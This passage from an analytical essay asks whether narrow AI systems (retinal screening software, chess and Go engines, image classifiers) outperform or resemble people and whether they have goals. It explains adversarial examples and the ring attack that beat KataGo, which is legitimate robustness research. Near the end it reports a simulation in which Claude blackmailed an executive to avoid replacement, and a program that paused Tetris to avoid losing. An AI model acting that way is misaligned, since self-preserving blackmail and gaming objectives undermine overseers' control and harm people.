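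Better tests have proved hard to build. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a collection meant to challenge newer systems, are mislabeled, although that figure rests partly on one volunteer's answers. People are no longer an obvious authority either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), trained annotators reviewed difficult ImageNet pictures again, this time with anonymous suggestions, including some from GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. They accepted GPT-4o's answer for about half of the pictures, either alone or alongside their earlier label.

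Both contests support the narrow claim that the networks matched a fixed set of labels more often than the people who took the test. Sight also involves finding objects, judging distances, following movement and noticing things nobody asked about.

### Whether labelling is acting

A critic may say that image classifiers are irrelevant to the argument from narrow systems because they only produce labels. Chai and Railton gave this as the reason people do not usually consider them agents. The critic is right about a classifier by itself, since nothing else happens when a program on somebody's laptop labels a holiday photograph "beach".

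But the same program can be part of a larger system in which the label opens a gate, stops a production line or selects a target for a weapon. If nobody reviews the label first, the whole system takes in information and acts on it without human direction, so it has operational autonomy. The classifier makes the only non-routine decision in that process. Like the classifier, Deep Blue produced only an output, the names of moves, and a person carried them out.

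The clearest example is IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes to the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The disease can cause blindness, but treatment works best before the patient has noticed anything. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR for use in ordinary clinics. Muoio reports in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy* that the agency described it as the first such system to give a screening decision that no clinician needs to interpret.

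A member of the clinic's staff photographs the patient's eyes and uploads the pictures. The system then returns a label and an instruction. If it detects more than mild retinopathy, it reports this and advises the patient to see an eye specialist. Otherwise, it reports a negative result and advises another screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* adds that the system, now called LumineticsCore, sends its result directly to the patient's health record.

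People still take the photographs, and a doctor can refer a patient despite a negative result. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* points out that the system screens patients rather than making a final diagnosis, and that "autonomous" means only that no physician reviews the pictures at the point of care. After a positive result, a specialist examines the patient and can correct a mistake. The system's autonomy matters most after a negative result, because the patient may not be examined again for a year.

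Under this arrangement, the manufacturer also accepts contractual liability for the system's results in place of the clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This would make little sense if the program only advised a doctor.

### The trial of IDx-DR

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the authorisation. In 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites in the United States. The staff who operated the system had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training.

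IDx-DR has separate detectors for the signs that doctors look for, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Most of these detectors are convolutional networks trained on more than a million small pieces of retinal photographs. Another learned program combines their outputs into a result for the patient.

The trial compared IDx-DR's results with evidence from more detailed images than the system's own. Certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and scanned the retina in cross-section. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without knowing IDx-DR's results. IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to it until the trial ended.

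For 819 participants the trial had both a usable result from IDx-DR and a complete expert grading.

| | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts did not |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR said "refer" | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR said "rescreen" | 25 | 556 |

The test detected 173 of the 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 people without it, a specificity of 89.5%. The published figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, differ slightly because they come from a statistical model chosen in advance. The model for specificity corrected for the extra high-risk patients recruited partway through the trial.

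Most of the cases IDx-DR missed were less urgent. It caught 37 of the 38 participants whose disease threatened their sight according to the expert photographs, and 47 of 51 when the cross-sectional scans were also counted.

Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists examining patients in person detected only 33%, 34% or 73% of cases by the same standard. This suggests the system may be more sensitive than a routine examination, but the trial did not include doctors for comparison. A specialist can also notice other diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR's instruction for six of them was to come back in a year. It had no category for glaucoma, so it could not report a sign that a doctor might have seen.

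### Why half of the positive results can be false

A sensitivity of 87.2% means that the test detects 87.2% of the people who have the disease. The share of people with a positive result who have the disease also depends on how common it is among those tested. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have more than mild retinopathy.

- Of the 100 patients with the disease, the system refers 87 and misses 13.
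- Of the 900 without it, the system clears 816 and refers 84.

The clinic makes 171 referrals, and only 87 of those patients have the disease. In general, with prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity c, the share of positive results that are correct is:

s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

In the trial, about 24% of participants had the disease, and 73% of positive results were correct. With the same software, that share would be 51% if 10% of participants had the disease, and 16% if only 2% did.

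A real trial of a later system, AEYE-DS, produced a similar result. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, by the system's makers, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), reports a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%. With a prevalence of 12.3%, only 60% of the positive results were correct.

The screening is still useful despite these figures. In the clinic with 10% prevalence, a positive result raises a patient's chance of disease from 10% to 51%, and a negative result lowers it to about 1.5%. A false positive sends the patient to a specialist, who will find no serious disease and prescribe no treatment. The same proportion of errors would be intolerable in a system that went straight from a positive result to surgery, or from a suspected missile launch to a counterattack.

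### Who chooses the errors

A classifier of this kind produces a score, and somebody has to set the threshold at which the system refers a patient to a specialist. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also refers more healthy people. In the invented example below, one program scores 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Refer at a score of | Cases caught | Cases missed | Healthy people referred |
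|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 97 | 3 | 270 |
| 50 or more | 87 | 13 | 84 |
| 80 or more | 70 | 30 | 18 |

Every row uses the same program and the same scores. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a needless referral, the middle threshold does the least harm, with a total of 13 × 10 + 84 = 214, against 300 for the lowest and 318 for the highest. If a missed case is twenty times as bad, the lowest threshold is best, with 330 against 344 for the middle and 618 for the highest. Labelled pictures, however many there are, can't show whether ten or twenty is right.

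IDx-DR acts alone on each patient, but it follows a policy that people chose for all patients. Its makers fixed its threshold before the trial began and agreed with the FDA on targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. People also decided what should happen when the system could not read a picture. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) report in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* that, with a later version, patients with unreadable pictures received a referral, the more cautious choice.

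Thresholds also complicate comparisons with experts. The 2024 trial used a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina, and the Wisconsin readers graded the same pictures as the software. Measured per eye against the full set of photographs and scans, the software's sensitivity was 79.6% and the readers' was 67.2%. The readers' specificity was 99.8%, against 88.4% for the software, so they raised far fewer false alarms. Abràmoff and colleagues present the difference in sensitivity as a significant advantage for the software, but the readers may have demanded stronger evidence before calling an eye diseased. These figures alone are not enough to tell which reads pictures better.

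The software also missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. The readers missed the same 14 and nine others. In most of the 14, the damage lay outside the area the camera photographed, so better training could not have helped the software detect it.

### Autonomous screening since 2018

The FDA has since cleared several competitors, including EyeArt in 2020. In 2024, AEYE-DS became the first fully autonomous system cleared for a handheld camera, according to HCPLive's *FDA Authorizes Autonomous AI for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2024). The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) lists iPredict-DR as cleared in July 2026.

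It is unclear how many clinics use these systems. IDx-DR's manufacturer has reported that more than 1,000 clinics use it, but Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who work for or with a competitor, estimate that IDx-DR and EyeArt together do less than 0.1% of US screenings. The systems' main benefit may be convenience rather than accuracy. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician describes a randomised trial among young people with diabetes. Everyone offered autonomous screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist as usual.

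The largest recent comparison comes from England, where trained human graders examine photographs from a national screening programme. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested eight commercial systems on 201,438 screening visits in north-east London. The researchers had no commercial interest in any of the systems. They invited 25 manufacturers, including the maker of IDx-DR, but IDx-DR was not among the eight systems tested.

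The systems detected between 83.7% and 98.7% of the cases that needed referral. For the most advanced form of the disease, they detected between 95.8% and 99.5%, while the first human grader to see the pictures had detected 96.4% in records from a longer period. This comparison favours the human graders because the final human grade counted as the correct answer. When a first grader found no disease, a colleague checked only one case in ten, so the first grader's answer automatically counted as correct in the other nine.

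The systems differed much more in their false alarms. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the best system flagged 4.3% and the worst 61.4%. Some of that spread may come from different thresholds and some from differences in quality. An American study of seven systems, also described in Retinal Physician, had less encouraging results, with sensitivity ranging from 51% to 86% and most systems doing no better than human graders. Even for this one disease, whether classifiers outperform people depends on the product, the patients and the standard of truth.

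Rudnicka and colleagues recommend a more cautious arrangement than the American one. The software would sort the pictures, and human graders would examine every case it flagged. In the version British researchers have evaluated, people also check a random 10% of the negative results. The other 90% go out without human review, so even this supervised system acts alone for most healthy patients and for most of the sick ones it misses. The random checks can still reveal such mistakes. A clinic that relies on autonomous screening alone lacks that feedback, as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes, and may learn of a missed case only when the patient returns with worse eyes.

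## How far these systems resemble human thinkers

Step 3 of the argument holds that these systems do not work as people do. Matching results cannot settle this, because IDx-DR and an eye specialist may give the same diagnosis for the same patient but reach it in different ways. A program could also resemble people by sharing their concepts, such as king safety in chess, or by making the same mistakes. The evidence on concepts partly contradicts step 3, while the evidence on mistakes strongly supports it.

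### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so any human concepts in its network must have come from play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports a search for such concepts by a team that included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion.

The researchers defined a concept as any rule that turns a chess position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complicated ones score king safety or piece mobility. Many of the rules came from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation function, and the researchers wrote another 116.

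The main part of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, each of which turns a position into 16,384 numbers called activations. For each concept and each layer, the researchers fitted a probe, a formula that tries to predict the concept from the activations:

predicted value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Each a is an activation, each w is a weight and b is a constant. The researchers kept the probes simple and penalised them for using many activations, because a more powerful probe might have computed king safety itself, and its success would then have revealed nothing about AlphaZero.

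They fitted most probes to 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on other positions, and scored them as follows:

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

Suppose three positions have king-safety scores of 1, 2 and 6. Guessing their average, 3, every time gives a total squared error of 4 + 1 + 9 = 14. A probe that predicts 1, 3 and 5 has a total squared error of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so its r² is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86, where a perfect probe would score 1.

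A complete description of the board contains everything needed to calculate these concepts, so a probe might succeed even if the network had calculated none of them. The researchers therefore trained some probes on the board description alone, and trained others to predict random numbers instead of concepts. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from the board, which suggests that the network had done part of the calculation.

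Probes of AlphaZero's network predicted Stockfish 8's overall score of a position with an r² above 0.75 by the tenth layer, once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network seems to look slightly ahead even without its search. A second training run gave similar results. Some concepts were hard to find, especially ones about pawns.

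The probe for Stockfish's score made its worst errors in 12 test positions, where it gave a far higher estimate of White's chances than Stockfish's formula did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. The formula can leave out such captures because Stockfish's search follows them up separately. AlphaZero's search does not extend in that way, so its network's evaluation has to reflect them.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure correlation. A probe can show that the activations contain information about king safety, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose a move. The probe may also have detected something that merely tends to accompany king safety. There is no threshold of r² above which a network definitely has a concept.

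In a later study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) found the patterns of activations in AlphaZero's network that went with certain human strategic themes, such as vacating a square for another piece. When they strengthened a pattern slightly, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. At least some of the human concepts detectable in the network therefore seem to influence AlphaZero's moves.

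### Ideas that grandmasters did not have

Schut and colleagues mainly wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They searched for patterns of activations associated with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones, and if another AI program could learn the concept from examples. They then turned each concept into a set of chess puzzles.

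Four leading grandmasters attempted the puzzles: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first attempted one set without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports the scores without matching them to players.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
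|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the tests were small. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player solved one more puzzle than before, and the four together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and they accept that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so some of the gain may be due to practice or easier puzzles.

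One puzzle shows the kind of idea the players had missed. A grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on a natural square straight away. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which invited Black to drive it back with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, which would allow White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and still stand better.

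Chess beginners learn to control the centre, bring out their pieces and get the king to safety, and these rules also shape how experts look at a position. AlphaZero gave less weight than human players to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity, and it switched readily from one side of the board to the other. It showed no preference for a quick win, because its training did not reward one, whereas people often simplify a winning position to save energy and avoid mistakes. Schut and colleagues offer these explanations as conjectures.

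Even so, the grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's new ideas once they had seen them, and often praised them. AlphaZero seems to use many of the same concepts as strong players but to combine and rank them differently. The claim that it does not think about chess as people do is therefore too strong if it means they share no concepts. The claim is safer if it is about method, since AlphaZero examines tens of thousands of positions a second and no grandmaster does.

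### Pictures that mislead machines

Image classifiers learn from labels that people chose, but they don't appear to process pictures much as people do. Szegedy and colleagues (2013) gave the first strong evidence of this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They could change a network's answer by altering a picture so slightly that people noticed no difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

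*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that even very simple classifiers, which only multiply each number in the picture by a weight and add up the results, have the same problem. These classifiers make it easy to see how tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a picture consists of 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes every number by 0.004, about one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, always in the direction that raises the score for the wrong category. The total change is:

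150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6

Under the softmax formula, noise chosen to raise a category's score by 6 multiplies that category's odds against any other by about 400. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.02. A classifier can therefore cope well with ordinary noise but fail when someone chooses the noise.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that a picture designed to mislead one network often misled others, even those with different numbers of layers or different training pictures. People did not share this weakness. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* concluded that even classifiers with excellent test scores were not learning the concepts that determine the correct label.

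Nobody has found a general defence against adversarial attacks. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which researchers build a defence against known attacks and others then find an attack that gets past it. The theory is also unfinished, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent contribution.

### Shape and texture

Adversarial pictures show that networks can fail where people succeed, but they don't show which features networks use to classify an ordinary photograph. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) investigated this by comparing how people and convolutional networks classified pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the surface pattern of a clock.

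| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture. If a network names the shape in 100 pictures, the texture in 300 and something else in 600, its "shape bias" is 100 / (100 + 300), or 25%, even though most of its answers matched neither.

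Several later studies criticise the test. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that the pictures seemed to contain far more texture than shape, because the texture also filled the background. A network's preference for texture fell steadily as the background was faded to white. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the textures also carried colours and pieces of outline. It adds that people answered by clicking category icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

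People may also have ignored the textures because they could not recognise them. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) asked people to identify the shapes and textures in the original pictures and measured how well they agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. With a new set of clearer pictures, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

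The gap between 96% and 17% therefore exaggerates the difference between people and networks, at least in part. A rise in a network's score can be misleading too. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background, without changing the networks, raised ordinary networks' shape scores about as much as special training had with the original pictures.

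Newer models have narrowed the gap on this test, but size does not seem to be the main reason. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), researchers trained an ordinary convolutional network on pictures that imitated how a child's eyesight develops. The network came close to the human preference for shape and scored higher than every other model tested, including large models that handle both pictures and text. The version with the best balance lost a little accuracy. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that just removing fine detail from pictures also makes models behave more like people.

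However, preferring shape does not make a network see as people do. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) used altered pictures that lost their texture but kept their edges. The paper predicted that a vision transformer, a newer type of network that relies more on shape, would read these pictures better than a second convolutional network, but the transformer did worse.

A more direct test of likeness is whether people and machines get the same pictures wrong. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will agree by luck on 68% of pictures (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), counting them as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong. Researchers therefore subtract the agreement expected by luck:

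error consistency = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two observers agree on 84% of pictures, their error consistency is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. If they agree on 70%, it is only 0.06, although their accuracy is the same in both cases.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) applied this measure to distorted pictures. People's errors matched other people's more closely than almost any model's errors did. The models' accuracy also varied more across kinds of distortion than people's did. This comparison is better evidence that classifiers use different features from people, because it does not depend on the disputed mixtures of shape and texture.

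Writers often illustrate the danger of such features with a poorly documented story about a network that the US Army supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, the network did well until somebody noticed that all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise the weather. A network could make this mistake, but the story is not evidence that one did, because versions differ in their details and do not lead back to a published experiment.

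### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

KataGo, a free Go program that learns by self-play, is far stronger than any professional, so critics cannot blame its failures on a weak program, as they once could with classifiers. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

The attacking program trained much as AlphaZero did, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It could also use KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random moves and played early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

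The first attacker won with an end-of-game trick, which the researchers blocked with a simple rule. The second found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacker let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it lost the ring.

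The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is already well beyond human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacker was so bad at Go in general that amateurs could beat it. Go players therefore cannot all be ranked on a single scale of strength, since the attacker can beat KataGo, KataGo can beat amateurs, and amateurs can beat the attacker.

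People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would normally beat anyone. Other players have since used similar attacks against several other leading programs.

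KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after further training against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued until May 2024. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and a defender learned to counter it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional networks combine information from small patches of the board. They trained new attackers against each defence. The table shows how often these attackers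 won when the defender ran 65,536 simulations per move.

| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice with ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

The defences increased the computation needed for attacks. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the nine-round defender, beat it in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Every defended program still remained vulnerable to some version of the ring attack, even though people can easily counter all of them. The programs had learned to handle particular rings but not the general idea, which a novice can pick up from a short explanation.

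Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a ring attack may never come up. Their experiments do not prove this. The researchers suggest that training against more varied opponents might work better.

### Locked positions in chess

Chess engines have a milder weakness. An undated forum post, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, shows a position in which White has extra pieces but no way through a locked wall of pawns. Black can move the king back and forth forever, so the game is a draw, as a beginner can see. Stockfish scores the position as winning for White. It scores it as a draw only when its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

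Stockfish does poorly in chess positions where nothing can change. The cause is its limited search depth, as in Marsland's example of the doomed queen. A person sees that nothing can change without checking each move, while Stockfish examines millions of continuations and finds White still ahead in material in all of them. According to the post, the neural engine Leela Chess Zero does no better in such positions.

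This evidence is weaker than the studies of Go. It comes from one writer, who does not name the version of Stockfish, and a commenter mentions recent progress. Another commenter explains that Stockfish's developers accept a change only if test games show that it doesn't make the program weaker. Locked positions are so rare that code to recognise them has not strengthened the program enough to justify the added complexity. The gap may therefore reflect the developers' priorities rather than a limit on what engines can do.

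### Skill on ordinary cases and on chosen ones

The best support for the claim that these systems are not human-like is that they make errors people would not. KataGo lost a huge ring of stones in a way no competent Go player would, and an image classifier can mislabel a photograph of a panda because of a change too small to see. However, Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues, who reported that subtle adversarial changes to pictures influence people's perception too. The difference between these systems and people may therefore be partly one of degree.

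The same errors count against step 2, the claim that the systems outperform people. Tests of skill usually measure average performance on ordinary cases, such as games against normal opponents or unaltered photographs. A program can perform very well on average and still fail almost every time on cases that someone has chosen to exploit it. Which measure matters depends on where people use the program. An average over typical patients is a reasonable guide at an eye clinic, because patients do not normally try to deceive the camera, but an enemy has every reason to deceive a weapon that selects its own targets.

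One reply, from the post about Stockfish, is that an engine does not have to understand every position to dominate. The post gives Stockfish's rating as 3700 and the human record as 2882. Under the Elo formula, an 818-point lead gives an expected score of about 99%. The exact figure is unreliable, because engines and people earn their ratings against different opponents, but nobody doubts that Stockfish would beat any human over a match.

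The reply is convincing for Stockfish because Stockfish's weakness is hard to exploit. A human player would first have to survive long enough to lock the position, and would usually only draw. The reply fails for the versions of KataGo that Pelrine and others defeated, since an amateur who knew the trick could beat those versions repeatedly. Whether a gap matters in practice therefore depends on how easily an opponent can find it and steer the game towards it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had played against it and used it to analyse games, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. An engine's long record of beating people is only limited evidence that it has no such weakness.

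## Goals: whether a chess program wants to win

Chess engines work differently from people and make different mistakes, but players describe both in the same terms. They say that Stockfish wants to exchange queens or is trying to trap a bishop. It matters whether this is more than a figure of speech, because some critics of the argument from chess think that only a machine with goals can be dangerous, and that a chess program has none.

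### Three ways to predict a move

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how the opponent of a chess computer could predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances:

- From the physical stance, the opponent uses the laws of physics to trace signals through the machine's circuits. This would work in principle but take far too long. It is mainly useful for breakdowns, as when someone predicts that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.
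- From the design stance, the opponent assumes that the machine works as its makers intended and follows the instructions in its program step by step.
- From the intentional stance, the opponent works out what a rational player would do, given the goal of checkmate and the position on the board, and expects the machine to do that.

Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. The intentional stance still worked fairly well, although it fails whenever a machine plays worse than the opponent assumes. Anyone who expected KataGo to save its ring of stones, as a rational player would, overestimated it in this way. Today's chess engines are hard to predict because they play too well for people to work out their best move. But even a beginner who cannot predict any of Stockfish's moves can confidently predict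 that it will win.

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that people can predict a chess computer by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it could do nothing except play chess. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and argued that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, that is enough for the system to really have beliefs. He wrote that a chess computer declines to take your knight because it knows that it would eventually lose a rook if it did, and doesn't want that to happen.

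If anything whose behaviour can be predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it counts as having them, far too many things seem to qualify. Dennett considered the lectern in his lecture room, which behaves as if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He excluded it because everyone already knew it would stay put, so the supposed belief and desire predict nothing new. But attributing beliefs and desires to a chess computer, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, is often the only practical way to predict its moves.

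That answer might make whether something has beliefs depend on how clever the observer is. An engineer, for instance, can predict a thermostat without mentioning what it wants. Dennett replied with a story about Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords from physics alone. If they don't realise that many other movements would have placed the same order for shares, they have missed a real pattern. Similarly, someone who traced every signal in Deep Blue could predict its next move without noticing that it would have won the queen whatever its opponent replied.

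Dennett also explained why some systems have richer beliefs than others. An ordinary thermostat has hardly any beliefs about heat, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank if attached to different equipment. Suppose its makers added a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. The device would then be useful only for heating, and it would make much more sense to say its internal states were about heat.

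By this test, an engine can have beliefs about chess positions but about almost nothing else. Stockfish receives the same input in a championship as in a test by its developers, whether or not a physical board exists. If it wants to checkmate its opponent, it wants this without knowing who or what the opponent is.

### Wanting as persistence

Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) gives a related definition that also ignores a machine's internal workings. A system wants an outcome in this sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people would start talking about a blender's goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever its mechanism.

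Soares argues that wanting of this kind goes together with the ability to complete long tasks. A large engineering project runs into one unexpected problem after another, and a system can finish it only by returning to the same target after each one. If he is right, developers who make AI systems better at long tasks will also make them behave more as if they wanted things. He treats wanting as a matter of degree and counts a chess engine as a modest example, because an engine that wins however you play is reliably steering the board towards checkmate.

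Soares admits that his point seems almost true by definition, which limits what it can prove about danger. A critical review posted beneath his essay lists three ways a persistent system might still be safe. The system could also have a stronger desire to act with integrity. Its developers might build its goal so that betraying them never looks attractive, even in unfamiliar situations. Or people could keep humans involved in long tasks instead of building systems that complete them alone.

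Chess is an awkward example for Soares. If you overturn the board, or refuse to move the engine's pieces on its turn, the engine does nothing to stop you. It has no information that a game is happening in the physical world, yet it plans many moves ahead. Either the engine doesn't want to win, and long-range planning is possible without wanting, or it does want to win, and we can predict very little about what a machine will do in the world from knowing that it wants something.

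A chess engine is best described as wanting to win only within the space it can perceive and affect. The obstacles there are its opponent's moves, nearly all of which it overcomes. If someone swaps two pieces and enters the new position, the engine will even continue towards checkmate from there. But it can't detect that someone has overturned the board, and it could do nothing about it anyway. Saying what a system wants is therefore not very informative unless one also says which obstacles it can detect and what it can do about them.

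A general model that has learned from most of what people have written and can produce any text has a much larger range of possible behaviors than a chess program. If developers trained such a model relentlessly never to lose at chess, it might find ways to avoid losing that have nothing to do with good moves. The easiest way is not to play, which need not be sinister. In 2013 a program that Tom Murphy had written to play old video games paused Tetris just before losing and left it paused.

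### Two doubts about machine wants

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects all talk of what machines want. In *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), a response to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he starts from the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that follows instructions to turn an input into an output. Simple instructions can produce extremely complicated behaviour, and Rice's theorem shows that no general method can work out from a program's code what its output will be like. Fortnow thinks people mistake this complexity for desire. He sees an AI system's apparent pursuit of a goal as an effect of its training, not as evidence of independent agency. He worries more that people will misuse AI or trust it too much.

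Fortnow is right that neither complexity nor training gives a machine self-government, the ability to choose its own goals. But Soares's definition doesn't require independence, so it doesn't matter where the behaviour came from. A guard dog attacks burglars because it was trained to, but burglars should still expect it to attack. One reader also asked Fortnow whether human brains do anything other than compute. If they don't, the fact that a machine runs on simple instructions cannot by itself rule out its having goals.

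An essay published by Human Progress accepts that a chess program has a goal in a loose sense but denies that this should worry anyone. It discusses HAL 9000, the spaceship computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills members of the crew who plan to disconnect it. The essay calls a chess program's goal "circumscribed, myopic, and boxed into one particular game", and notes that no engine resists being switched off just before it delivers mate. The writer thinks that humans and animals want to survive because of natural selection, and that people wrongly expect the same of any intelligent machine.

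The essay is right about engines, but its claim that language models are completely indifferent to being shut down is less convincing. It describes a simulation in which Anthropic's Claude, playing an email agent at a fictional company, threatened to reveal an executive's affair unless he cancelled the plan to replace it. The writer attributes this to role-play, since every detail of the story pointed towards blackmail. By Soares's definition, the reason for the behaviour matters less than its reliability, and one threat in a contrived story is weak evidence that a model would protect itself in many different situations. But the writer concedes that a model can be dangerous even if it is only playing a role, and would not give today's agents unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account.

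The essay recommends giving future systems goals that apply only while the system is running and that new instructions always override. It also suggests reducing a system's reward to zero for any resistance to being shut down. This rule could help, but it punishes only the resistance that designers can detect, and it assumes they can get a system to learn exactly the goal they intended.

### Why AlphaZero cannot make itself general

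In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg ask whether a narrow program's goals could broaden as its skill improves. They attribute this idea to Nick Bostrom, who wrote that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously from powerful search processes. They think that however good AlphaZero became at chess, it could never turn itself into a general agent, one that acts in many different situations.

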